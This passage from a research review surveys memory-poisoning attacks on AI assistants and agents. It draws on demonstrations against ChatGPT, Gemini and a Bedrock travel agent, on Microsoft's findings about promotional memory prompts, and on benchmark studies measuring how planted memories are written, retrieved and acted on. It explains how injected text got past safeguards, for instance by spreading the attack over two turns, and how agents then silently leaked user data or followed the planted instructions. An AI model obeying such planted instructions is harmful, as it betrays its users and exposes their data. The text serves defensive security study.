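| Driving | 40.53% | 32.48% | 37.03% | 50.94% |
| Network traffic | 60.25% | 60.00% | 60.67% | 63.33% |

Agents that saved everything scored lower than those that used strict selection, by about 26 percentage points on health records, 18 on driving and 3 on network traffic. On health records and driving, saving everything was also worse than saving nothing. On network traffic, those two policies differed by three tasks out of 1,200, which is effectively no difference. Dong and colleagues attacked EHRAgent, the same health-records agent, and in their tests it saved every task. Saving everything therefore lets in an attacker's records, and it also does the most damage when there is no attacker.

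Xiong and colleagues call the underlying tendency experience-following, meaning that the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the old output. A comparison on the driving agent is better evidence of copying than this correlation, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The researchers reran each policy with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own past outputs with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and under the two looser policies the gap widened during the run. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples and stopped the agent from saving new ones. Performance still fell rapidly within 500 tasks, so bad examples do harm even when no new errors enter the log.

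A simple model shows how far such a loop can go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent retrieves one past record at random. It fails 20 per cent of tasks when that record is correct and 60 per cent when it is wrong. If p is the share of wrong records in the log, the failure rate on the next task is

0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 0.2 + 0.4p.

An agent that saves everything adds its failures to the log at this rate, so p approaches one third, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.4p. The failure rate therefore rises from 20 per cent and levels off at 33 per cent. If the agent imitated its records more closely and failed 90 per cent of the time after a wrong example, the rate would level off at 67 per cent. The damage depends on how strongly the agent imitates its records, but that imitation also makes the log useful when the records are good.

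Most operators can't use the strict rule because it requires knowing the correct answers already, and they have little need for an agent when they do. Xiong and colleagues intend the rule as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The realistic alternative is to let the language model judge which records to save. With this method, the agent working on health records achieved most of the gain, but the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing.

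Whether deleting records later helps also depends on the judge. One rule removed any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. On network traffic, this rule raised the success rate from 63.33 to 67.67 per cent with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.67 to 53.08 per cent with the language model as judge. The best success rate on health records, 42.88 per cent, came from a log that strict selection and deletion had reduced to 248 records. The agent that saved everything had 2,411 records and succeeded less than a third as often.

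An error can outlast the record it started in. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that also save rules and summaries drawn from their past tasks. A faulty rule leads to faulty runs, and the agent derives the same rule from those runs, so the error persists even without direct reuse of the original rule. They had more success with a design that saves only what happened and writes new guidance for each task. Planted records could persist in the same way. If the agent saves every task, then each time MINJA diverts a victim's question, the log gains another false record, this one from an honest user. An operator who deleted everything the attacker submitted would leave that record in place.

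## Planted memories in commercial assistants

The attacks on agents' logs took place in research systems. For commercial assistants, most of the evidence comes from security researchers who planted memories in ChatGPT, in Gemini and in an agent on Amazon's platform. They wanted to show that an attack was possible and did not measure how often it failed. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant favourable memories about themselves in other people's assistants.

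### ChatGPT in 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, examined ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. The model had a tool for saving notes about the user, and the application put them into the context of each new chat. An attacker therefore mainly had to get a note saved, because later chats were almost certain to include it.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post from May 2024, describes three ways to plant memories in ChatGPT. When a user referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each item on a list in the document as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT read them but at first saved nothing. Rehberger occasionally got it to save memories from them, but not reliably. He concluded that no fixed rule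 was blocking the tool and that the resistance probably came from a language model. A rule in the application's code, such as a ban on saving memories once a chat contains outside content, would have blocked the attack however the page was worded.

Rehberger could use the same weakness to create dozens of false memories at once or to delete all the existing ones. The only warning was a "Memory updated" notice, which the user could click to see what had changed. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that false memories corrupt the user's profile and every conversation that draws on it. In a follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he planted a memory that stopped ChatGPT from working in later chats on any subject until the user removed it. By contrast, the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues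 tested jam only the query they were written for.

Rehberger's most serious demonstration combined memory with an older data leak. If a chat application loads images from any address, a hostile instruction can make the model write the user's data into an image address, and loading the image then sends the data to the attacker's server. Rehberger had reported this in April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version, and the later macOS and Android apps had the same flaw. On its own, the leak exposed one conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that once a web page got the instruction into memory, the macOS app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, in that chat and all later ones. The user saw nothing unusual, because the image could be invisible.

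Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024. His original attack text stopped working in July, but he found another that worked. In September, OpenAI fixed the leak in the app but left the memory tool unchanged, so a website or document could still store false memories. Users had to find and delete any bad notes themselves.

### Gemini in February 2025

Google had given Gemini a safeguard that ChatGPT lacked for documents and images. Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including the one for saving memories, while it was processing outside content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger bypassed this safeguard by spreading the attack over two turns of the conversation. He uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Gemini summarised the document and ended with a question. When the user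 answered, Gemini treated the answer as a request to save the attacker's notes.

The notes were deliberately silly and included claims that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When Rehberger later asked Gemini his age, it relied on the false note. Such memories last until the user deletes them from the page where Gemini lists what it has saved, although Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, which quotes Ars Technica, calls them permanent. Gemini also displayed a notice linking to that page whenever it saved something.

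Rehberger told Google about the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying trick. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low but did not rule out fixing it later. The likelihood rating is defensible, since the victim has to open a hostile document, keep chatting and then overlook the notice. Only paying subscribers had the memory feature at the time. The impact rating is harder to defend for the individual user, because a stored falsehood may affect advice on matters unrelated to the document.

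### An agent on Amazon's platform in October 2025

In both of Rehberger's cases, the model called a tool to save a note. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a system that writes its memory automatically. Lu and Chen attacked a travel assistant they had built on Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents. When a session ends, a language model summarises it, and the service adds the summary to the system instructions of the user's later sessions, for up to 365 days if the developer chooses.

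The summariser receives the whole transcript, including the text of any web page the agent has fetched. Its default instructions include "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation", which is risky when an outsider wrote part of that conversation. In the test, the victim asked the assistant to read a page about national parks that contained invisible text. Because of the text's layout, the summariser treated it as part of its own instructions and added a made-up goal for the agent to the summary.

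The reply in the first session looked normal because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the conversation. In the scenario, the victim came back several days later to book a trip. The agent made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server through its tool for reading web pages, without telling the user. The attack worked through summarising, which Dash and colleagues had listed among the ways agents write to memory without an explicit instruction, so there was no save command for the user to notice or refuse.

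This was a demonstration under easy conditions. Lu and Chen attacked their own bot, ran it on one model (Amazon's Nova Premier) and left off two optional protections, a check of the user's input and a filter called Guardrails. They give no success rate. Each user had a separate memory, so the poison could not spread to other users. Amazon replied that the problem is easy to mitigate using Guardrails with its prompt-attack setting on. Unit 42 accepts that the protections can stop this attack and does not call the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock, but considers prompt injection in general unsolved. Both companies sell such filters, and the article reports no test of the attack with Guardrails on.

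Other security companies kept finding weaknesses in ChatGPT. Tenable's *HackedGPT* presents seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from users' memories. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data before it answered any question. This attack closely resembles Rehberger's from 2024. The similarity suggests that fixing leaks one at a time does little as long as outside content can write to memory.

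### Companies that plant their own recommendations

In the work described so far, researchers attacked their own accounts or agents. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts aimed at real users. Its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

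Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with a message already filled in. The links used to plant memories were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page, though some arrived by email. The reader gets the expected summary, but the message also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points, for the assistant to store.

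Unlike the hidden text in the earlier demonstrations, these links put the promotional message where the user normally types, so the assistant has little reason to doubt that the user wants the note saved. An assistant that reads a hostile web page could in principle trust the page less than it trusts the user. The user can see the prompt by hovering over the link or reading the message box, although few people are likely to read a long address before they click.

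Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by language models. A business can install a plugin without knowing anything about prompt injection, and its marketing staff may see the button as ordinary search optimisation. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to manipulating search rankings.

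The report counts attempts. It does not establish how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether a saved note changed any later recommendation. Microsoft says only that the effectiveness and persistence of the prompts varied between assistants and over time. Some invented numbers show how much this leaves open. If 10,000 people clicked, assistants saved the note for 30 per cent of them, 20 per cent of those users later asked a relevant question that brought it back, and the note changed 10 per cent of those answers, then

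10,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 60

people would have received altered advice. With a write rate of zero the number would be zero, and with ten times as many clicks it would be 600. Microsoft's figures are compatible with all three. Its examples of harm, such as a small business that collapses after a poisoned assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are hypothetical, as Microsoft itself makes clear.

The use rate is especially hard to guess. The finance assistant in the Stanford student project retrieved nearly all of its false notes but rarely acted on them. A note that some website is trustworthy might have more influence, because nothing else in the conversation is likely to contradict it, or less, because it does not contain the answer to any question.

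The count also does not show how common the practice is. A search of email misses buttons whose links nobody has emailed, so 31 companies may be far too low a figure for the web as a whole. All 50 prompts contained expressions such as "remember" or "in future conversations", the kind of wording Microsoft recommends that its customers search for. If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts with subtler wording. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also exaggerates the result, misreporting the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies" and presenting biased recommendations as an established effect.

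Even so, this is the best evidence that anyone outside a laboratory wants to poison assistants' memories, and it shows that the motive need not be criminal. A company gains if an assistant recommends it, and planting the suggestion costs almost nothing. Microsoft also describes a possible second stage. Many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable might give more weight to a hostile comment there. Microsoft reports no case of this.

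Microsoft, which makes Copilot, one of the targeted assistants, says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The defences it lists are filters for known attack patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring and a settings page where users can delete memories. Separating instructions from content should help less here, because the promotional text arrives as the user's own message. The main difficulty for users is that they have little reason to look for planted notes. Microsoft warns that users who suspected manipulation wouldn't know how to check for it, but the same article explains how to find and remove the notes. *Guarding AI memory*, a follow-up from June, adds that systems usually don't write memories while the user is interacting with them, which disrupts the usual practice of having a person approve each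 step. Microsoft (2026) treats this as a governance problem.

### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals already use the software supply chain to reach people who build and use AI agents. In May 2026 the security company Socket described TrapDoor, a campaign that planted malicious code in three public software package registries. The campaign involved more than 34 packages in over 384 versions, with the first activity on 22 May (The Hacker News, 2026). The packages were designed to steal passwords, keys, wallets and browser data from targets that included cryptocurrency and AI developers.

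Such a campaign matters for memory because code on a developer's machine can, in principle, edit the standing instruction files that many coding agents read at the start of each session. An altered file would remain after the package that altered it was removed. But the TrapDoor figures measure the spread of a credential-stealing program, not how many memories were poisoned or whether any agent later behaved differently.

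Security companies kept issuing warnings during 2026, mostly based on demonstrations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have shown the technique on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page made a travel assistant remember a fake booking provider and recommend it later.

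In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, is more restrained. He says that attackers are not yet using the technique broadly and that the people demonstrating it are mainly security researchers, but he expects attackers to adopt it later as a quiet way to stay inside a system. Microsoft found businesses promoting themselves and no hackers, which is compatible with his view. His assessment carries some weight because people in his line of work have more to gain from exaggerating a threat than from playing it down.

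However, this is only one expert's judgement, and Kasabji gives a reason why cases might go unnoticed. A poisoned memory may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security software to detect, and the bad advice may come weeks after the user read the page that caused it. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety here than for ransomware, whose victims know at once that something is wrong. Controlled tests like those of Pulipaka and colleagues can measure how often an attack works on an assistant, but not how many people encounter one. The companies that run the assistants could find out more easily by searching saved memories for known promotional prompts and counting the matches, but Microsoft's published figures cover only the links.

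## A document that writes a false memory about the user

In a May 2026 study, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often a hostile document plants a false memory in an assistant and how often that memory changes later answers. Their attacker controls only a document the user shares with the assistant, such as an email, a report or a code file. The attacker wants the assistant to save a particular statement about the user, for example that she prefers KitchenAid mixers to every other brand.

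The attacker can use the same passage to carry any such statement in any document. To find this passage, the researchers had one language model propose wordings and explain why earlier ones had failed, while another played the assistant. None of the six models they later tested took part in the search, so an attacker would not need access to the model he targets. He can also reword the false statement so that its embedding is closer to those of questions the user is likely to ask, much as in PoisonedRAG.

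### The documents and the false memories

The test set has 700 pairs of a document and a goal, which is the false memory the attacker wants saved. The documents come from 15 sources, including court opinions, patents, news articles and tweets. Five hundred of the goals concern behaviour and give the user an invented brand loyalty, political belief or personal detail, such as credit card debt or diabetes. The other 200 concern actions and are instructions for how an agent should do its work, such as copying backups to an outside server or leaving a safety clause out of offer letters. In each test, the user asks an ordinary question about the document without mentioning memory.

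The researchers tested two ways of writing memory. In the first, the assistant saves notes itself with a memory tool, as ChatGPT does. In the second, a separate manager model reads the exchange afterwards and selects what to keep, as in the open-source system Mem0. The manager in these tests received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so it could store the false statement only if the reply contained it.

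### Which models saved the false memory

The table shows write rates without any added defence. An AI judge compared each saved note with the attacker's goal and counted it only if the meaning matched.

| Model | Behaviour, assistant writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Action, assistant writes | Action, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
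| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the fewest memories in every column, but it still saved almost two thirds of the behaviour goals when it controlled the tool. An appendix gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2 per cent, without explaining the difference. The gap between models is clearer with an older attack, which hides the goal in a fake user review. That attack succeeded on 62 to 79 per cent of behaviour goals with Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek, on less than 5 per cent with the GPT models, and on none with Claude.

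Write rates were lower with a manager, but how much lower depended on which model was the manager. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five managers. Averaged over the six assistants, the write rate ranged from 24.3 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main tests used Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would probably have lowered the rates in the table considerably.

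The models also differed in what they told the user. When Claude saved nothing, it openly refused in 42 per cent of behaviour cases and 61 per cent of action cases, often warning that the file contained an embedded instruction. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 2 per cent or less and otherwise nearly always answered the question without mentioning the instruction. This protects the memory equally well, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may pass it on to a colleague whose assistant is less careful.

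### How the surrounding software presents the document

The researchers couldn't run most of these tests inside the commercial products, so they rebuilt each product's set-up, partly from leaked system prompts, and then swapped the set-ups between models. The table gives write rates on 100 goals, half of them behaviour goals and half action goals.

| Model | ChatGPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
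|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from accepting nearly everything to accepting almost nothing, although the model and the attack stayed the same. The 99.8 per cent in the first table therefore applies to GPT-5.5 in a copy of ChatGPT's set-up and is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other set-ups.

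One likely reason is the way the document appears. In the ChatGPT-style set-up it is plain text with no wrapper, so a request at the end of the document can look like the start of the user's message. The Claude-style set-up encloses the document in labelled tags, and the Gemini-style one puts it in a structured record with a file name. But the swap also changed the system prompt and the memory tool, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The nine weaknesses that Dash and colleagues identify lie in system prompt design and agent architecture as well as model capabilities.

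Some of Claude's resistance seems to come from the model itself. In the ChatGPT-style set-up, it saved 98 per cent of the behaviour goals, about as many as the other two models. But it saved only 56 per cent of the action goals, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent for Gemini. Safety training that makes a model wary of harmful commands would explain this, since a false brand preference doesn't look harmful.

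Because the set-ups were reconstructions, the researchers also tried 25 documents by hand on each of four live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. Gemini saved it in 16, a result missing from the main text. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not save memories even though the feature was on, or that it had saved one that never appeared in the user's list.

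The researchers picked attacks that had already worked on the same model in the simulation, so these figures are not success rates for the live products. If the simulation was faithful, nearly all of the attacks should have worked again. All six action memories tried on Claude worked, for example, but they came from the small minority that had succeeded in the simulation. An attacker with a new action goal should expect a success rate much closer to 6.5 per cent. The live test suggests that the simulation was faithful for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi but less so for Gemini. The test covered only the writing of memories, not their later use.

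### What happens in later conversations

To study how models retrieve and use false memories separately from how they write them, Pulipaka and colleagues directly asked each model to save the false statements and kept its paraphrases. When a model refused, they used another model's paraphrase. They tested 400 of these memories in new sessions without the hostile document. For behaviour goals, each session was a conversation of three to six turns. For action goals, an agent worked on a task in a simulated workspace built with the agent software OpenClaw.

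Half of the sessions were on a subject related to the false memory, such as baking equipment for a memory about KitchenAid, and the other half were on unrelated subjects. The retrieval rates below come from a separate model that picked out the relevant memories. For the use rates, the false memory was always in the context. Each range covers the six models.

| Goal | Later session | Retrieval rate | Use rate |
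|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Relevance affects both retrieval and use, so its effects multiply. At DeepSeek's rates, an agent would retrieve and use a stored behaviour memory in 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81 per cent of related conversations and 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3 per cent of unrelated ones. The comparison is reasonably fair for action goals, because the researchers created the unrelated sessions by shuffling existing tasks among agents with different memories. Yang and colleagues also found that poison reached tasks outside its target domain less often.

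The second figure depends on a retriever that can leave a memory out. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested retrieval by embeddings, which always returns a fixed number of memories, in stores of 40 to 60 memories. When set to return 15, it retrieved 34 to 44 per cent of the behaviour memories in unrelated conversations. A random draw of 15 would have picked each memory 25 to 38 per cent of the time, so much of this was due to the number returned. When set to return five, it retrieved between 3 and 6 per cent.

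Shortening the list to five places did not help with action goals, as embeddings still retrieved at least 98 per cent of these memories in unrelated tasks. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between requests to an agent and instructions about how it should work. The other memories were harmless facts about the user, which probably resembled a work task much less. In a store full of genuine work instructions, the false one would have had more competition for a place on the list.

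The models that saved false memories most often did not always use them most often. The two GPT models saved nearly every behaviour goal but had the lowest use rates in related conversations, at 42 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.5, compared with 69 per cent for Claude. On action goals, Claude had the lowest use rate at 60 per cent, while the others ranged from 79 to 89 per cent.

The paper is inconsistent about these last figures. Its introduction gives 60 to 89 per cent as the rate at which agents retrieve injected memories, but its results table gives that range as the rate at which agents use retrieved memories for related action goals, where retrieval was 94 to 98 per cent. The paper's abstract correctly presents the range as a share of successful retrievals, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues' abstract on the website of the conference ICML presents it as a share of successful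 injections. The share of successful injections is lower, about 56 to 85 per cent, because some injected memories are not retrieved. The range also applies only to related tasks, a condition that neither abstract mentions.

### How the AI judges scored use

Two AI judges decided whether a memory had affected a session. Kimi K2.5 rated the memory's influence on behaviour from 1 (none or very low) to 4 (dominant), and every rating above 1 counted as use. The researchers calibrated this judge on 50 human ratings and report a weighted kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, and the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0.73 is good, but the judge could still be wrong in borderline cases.

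The low threshold matters more than the judge's errors, because a rating of 2 needs only one mild or brief cue in line with the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5 scored above 1 in 54 of the 100 related conversations but reached 3 or 4 in only 37. A model asked about mixers might mention KitchenAid even without the false memory, and only a control run of the same conversations without it could separate those cases.

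For action goals, the other judge checked the agent's tool calls and changed files for evidence. A human audit of 80 of its decisions found two errors, both false alarms. The judge defined use broadly, counting agents that attempted the action or asked for missing details, so a use rate of 89 per cent does not mean that 89 per cent of the attacks did damage.

### From the document to the changed answer

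Multiplying GPT-5.5's separate rates for behaviour goals and related conversations gives

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

If only ratings of 3 and 4 counted as use, the result would be 0.34. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the attack end to end on five of the models, using the exact memories the hostile documents produced. The table compares the results for behaviour goals and related conversations.

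| Model | Product of separate rates | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69.0% |

The product is slightly too low for every model. With 100 conversations per model, a gap of 8 points for any one model could be due to chance, but five gaps in the same direction suggest a systematic difference. The memories that the attack wrote may have been more persuasive than the paraphrases used in the separate tests.

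The end-to-end tests also seem to have used a different run or version of the attack. Both sets of tests cover the same 200 action goals, yet GPT-5.4 saved 97 per cent of them in the main results and 80 per cent in the end-to-end results. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the comparison is only a rough check, though it does support the general size of the effect.

For action goals in related tasks, success rates ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude to 66.0 per cent for Kimi. Claude's rate was low only because it saved just three of the 100 memories; it retrieved and acted on all three. In unrelated sessions, success never exceeded 1 per cent for behaviour goals or 5 per cent for action goals. Without a retriever, when every stored memory went into the context, the two GPT models acted on the false memory in 11 per cent of unrelated tasks.

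Each of these figures covers a single later session. The study didn't measure how long a false memory survives as the store grows, whether users notice and delete it, or how often a real user would raise the related subject. Even if the subject rarely comes up, a lasting memory has a good chance of taking effect. Suppose the subject came up in 2 per cent of a user's sessions, which is an invented figure. With GPT-5.5's measured rate of 58 per cent, the chance that the memory affected at least one of 100 sessions would be about 69 per cent if the sessions were independent. It would be about 50 per cent if each memory either always worked when the subject came up or never did.

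### Why plausible preferences work best

Pulipaka and colleagues call the main mechanism contextual assimilation. The model treats the false memory as useful background and works it into an answer that still does what the user asked. Someone who asks for help choosing a mixer gets real advice, with KitchenAid at the top of the list. Assistants with memory are supposed to personalise answers this way, so there is no conflict for the model to detect. The model usually ignores a memory about mixers in a conversation about tax law, where it has no obvious use.

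This also explains why invented personal facts are effective. Averaged over the six models and over related and unrelated conversations, the models used 40.0 per cent of them, compared with 41.5 per cent for product promotion and 28.0 per cent for attempts to give the user a political belief. If the memory contains a health condition, a careful assistant will take it into account, so a false one shapes the whole answer.

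Storage can also make a harmful instruction look more legitimate. Goals that involve leaking data were among the hardest to get into memory, because models tend to treat such requests in a document as suspicious. Once stored, however, they had the highest use rate of the four types of action goal for every model, between 44 and 67 per cent across related and unrelated tasks combined. A note that the user wants her backups sent to a certain address doesn't record that the address came from a stranger's file, so it looks to the agent like the user's own rule.

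*MemIncept* reports that single innocent-looking records have a weak effect, which seems to conflict with this result. The results may differ because of what the records contain. A log entry about one purchase from a supplier is only an example, which the agent may or may not follow, whereas a stored preference is a direct statement of what the user wants.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it separately. In the unrelated sessions, the false memory was both off-topic and useless for the task, so either could account for the low rates. A stricter test would keep the topic fixed and vary only how plausible it is that the user would want what the memory describes.

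## One poisoned message in five agent memory systems

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one later session at a time. An agent that works for someone every day may retrieve the same false record dozens of times, and each time it may write a new record that repeats the falsehood. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow one poisoned message through a series of tasks, and ran it on five open-source memory systems.

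Each run is a sequence of sessions with one task per session, such as paying a bill or creating a calendar event from an email. The agent starts every session with an empty context window, to which the software adds whatever the memory system retrieves. After the session, the memory system processes a record of what happened. In the main runs, the attacker acts only once, by adding text to the end of one tool result in the first session, such as an email the agent opens. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action in later tasks: send a certain email, transfer $10 to a certain account, send a direct message on Slack or recommend a certain hotel. Apart from the recommendation, an agent is unlikely to do these things by chance, so a control run matters less here than in Pulipaka and colleagues' study.

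The benchmark has 155 sequences. In 93 of them, every task comes from the same domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the domains, and the last 31 mix them after a long history of harmless chats.

### How the five systems store and retrieve

| System | Stored after each session | Retrieved before the next |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note that keeps much of the session's text, with links to related notes | Five notes, including linked ones |
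| Graphiti | The session's text, plus a graph of people, things and the relations between them | Ten relations from the graph, without the text |
| Letta | The session in a conversation history, plus an archive and a "core" memory that a background process updates | All of the core memory, plus five results each from the history and the archive |
| Mem0 | Separate facts that a language model extracts from the session | Twenty facts |
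| Memora | Facts and search cues, linked to the text they came from | Ten facts at first, often with the linked text |

The next table shows the single-domain results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The storage and retrieval columns refer to plain poison, an ordinary hostile instruction. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the optimised version by repeatedly revising the wording in a separate simulated environment, using a description of the memory system and reports of the stage at which earlier versions failed.

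| System | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected, plain | Later tasks affected, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti had similarly low rates with plain poison, but for different reasons. Mem0 stored less of it, probably because the model that extracts facts sometimes left the instruction out. Only 61 per cent of runs stored the poison, but 57 per cent of tasks retrieved it, so once stored it seems to have come back in most later tasks. Graphiti stored nearly all of the poison but returns only relations from its graph. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored text contained the exact instruction, but the retrieved relations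 omitted it. This protection is a side effect of the retrieval method, and a developer who changed Graphiti to return the full text would probably lose it.

In Letta, plain poison worked at least once in only 17 per cent of runs, close to the share of tasks it affected. So when it worked, it must have worked in most of the tasks that followed, probably because the instruction had entered the core memory, which the agent sees in every session. In A-MEM, it worked at least once in 46 per cent of runs, but less consistently from task to task.

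Optimisation improved different stages of the attack in different systems. It raised Mem0's storage rate from 61 to 77 per cent. In Letta, it mainly increased how often the agent acted on retrieved poison, from 24 to 64 per cent of cases. The optimised text could also be less visible at first. With Mem0, it made the agent take the attacker's action in 10 per cent of first sessions and 21 per cent of later tasks, so a normal first session was little evidence that the user was safe.

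The researchers reused the optimised texts on three other models, and Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks on all of them. Letta's share ranged from 4.9 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini to 46.3 per cent with Luna. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta retrieved the poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent, so the harm depends on the model as well as the memory system.

### Copies of the original record

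Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can retrieve poison. In persistence, it retrieves an original record from the poisoned session. In propagation, it retrieves a record poisoned later, either a new one or an older one that the system rewrote. For instance, if the agent obeys a stored instruction to email a stranger, the record of that session may describe the email as part of the job.

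Among tasks that retrieved any poison, 18 to 40 per cent retrieved at least one such copy when the poison was plain, and 37 to 63 per cent did when it was optimised, depending on the system. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of each new record, so the copies did not come from systems re-saving what they had retrieved. In Graphiti's optimised runs, 18 per cent of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved only copies, so deleting the original records would not have protected those tasks.

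The researchers suggest that several poisoned records together make an instruction look like established practice. That is plausible, but an instruction that agents obey more often also leaves more copies behind, so the number of copies and attack success would be correlated even if the copies had no effect on success.

### Agents that write and retrieve freely

Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on their benchmark MPBench, running both on the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The 3,240 tests cover all four ways of writing to memory that the team had identified. The "used" columns show how often stored poison changed behaviour in a related later session, so they measure retrieval and use together.

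| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for the user's next "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until it enters a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Made-up fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
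| Made-up record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the products gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save and to how it loads memory. Hermes puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, much as Letta does with its core memory, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

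They conclude that agents that store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. The mechanism makes sense, but two agents are a small sample, and these two differ in many other ways. A stronger test would change only one setting in one agent, such as whether memory loads automatically. The web, email and Slack tests also delivered the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in practice.

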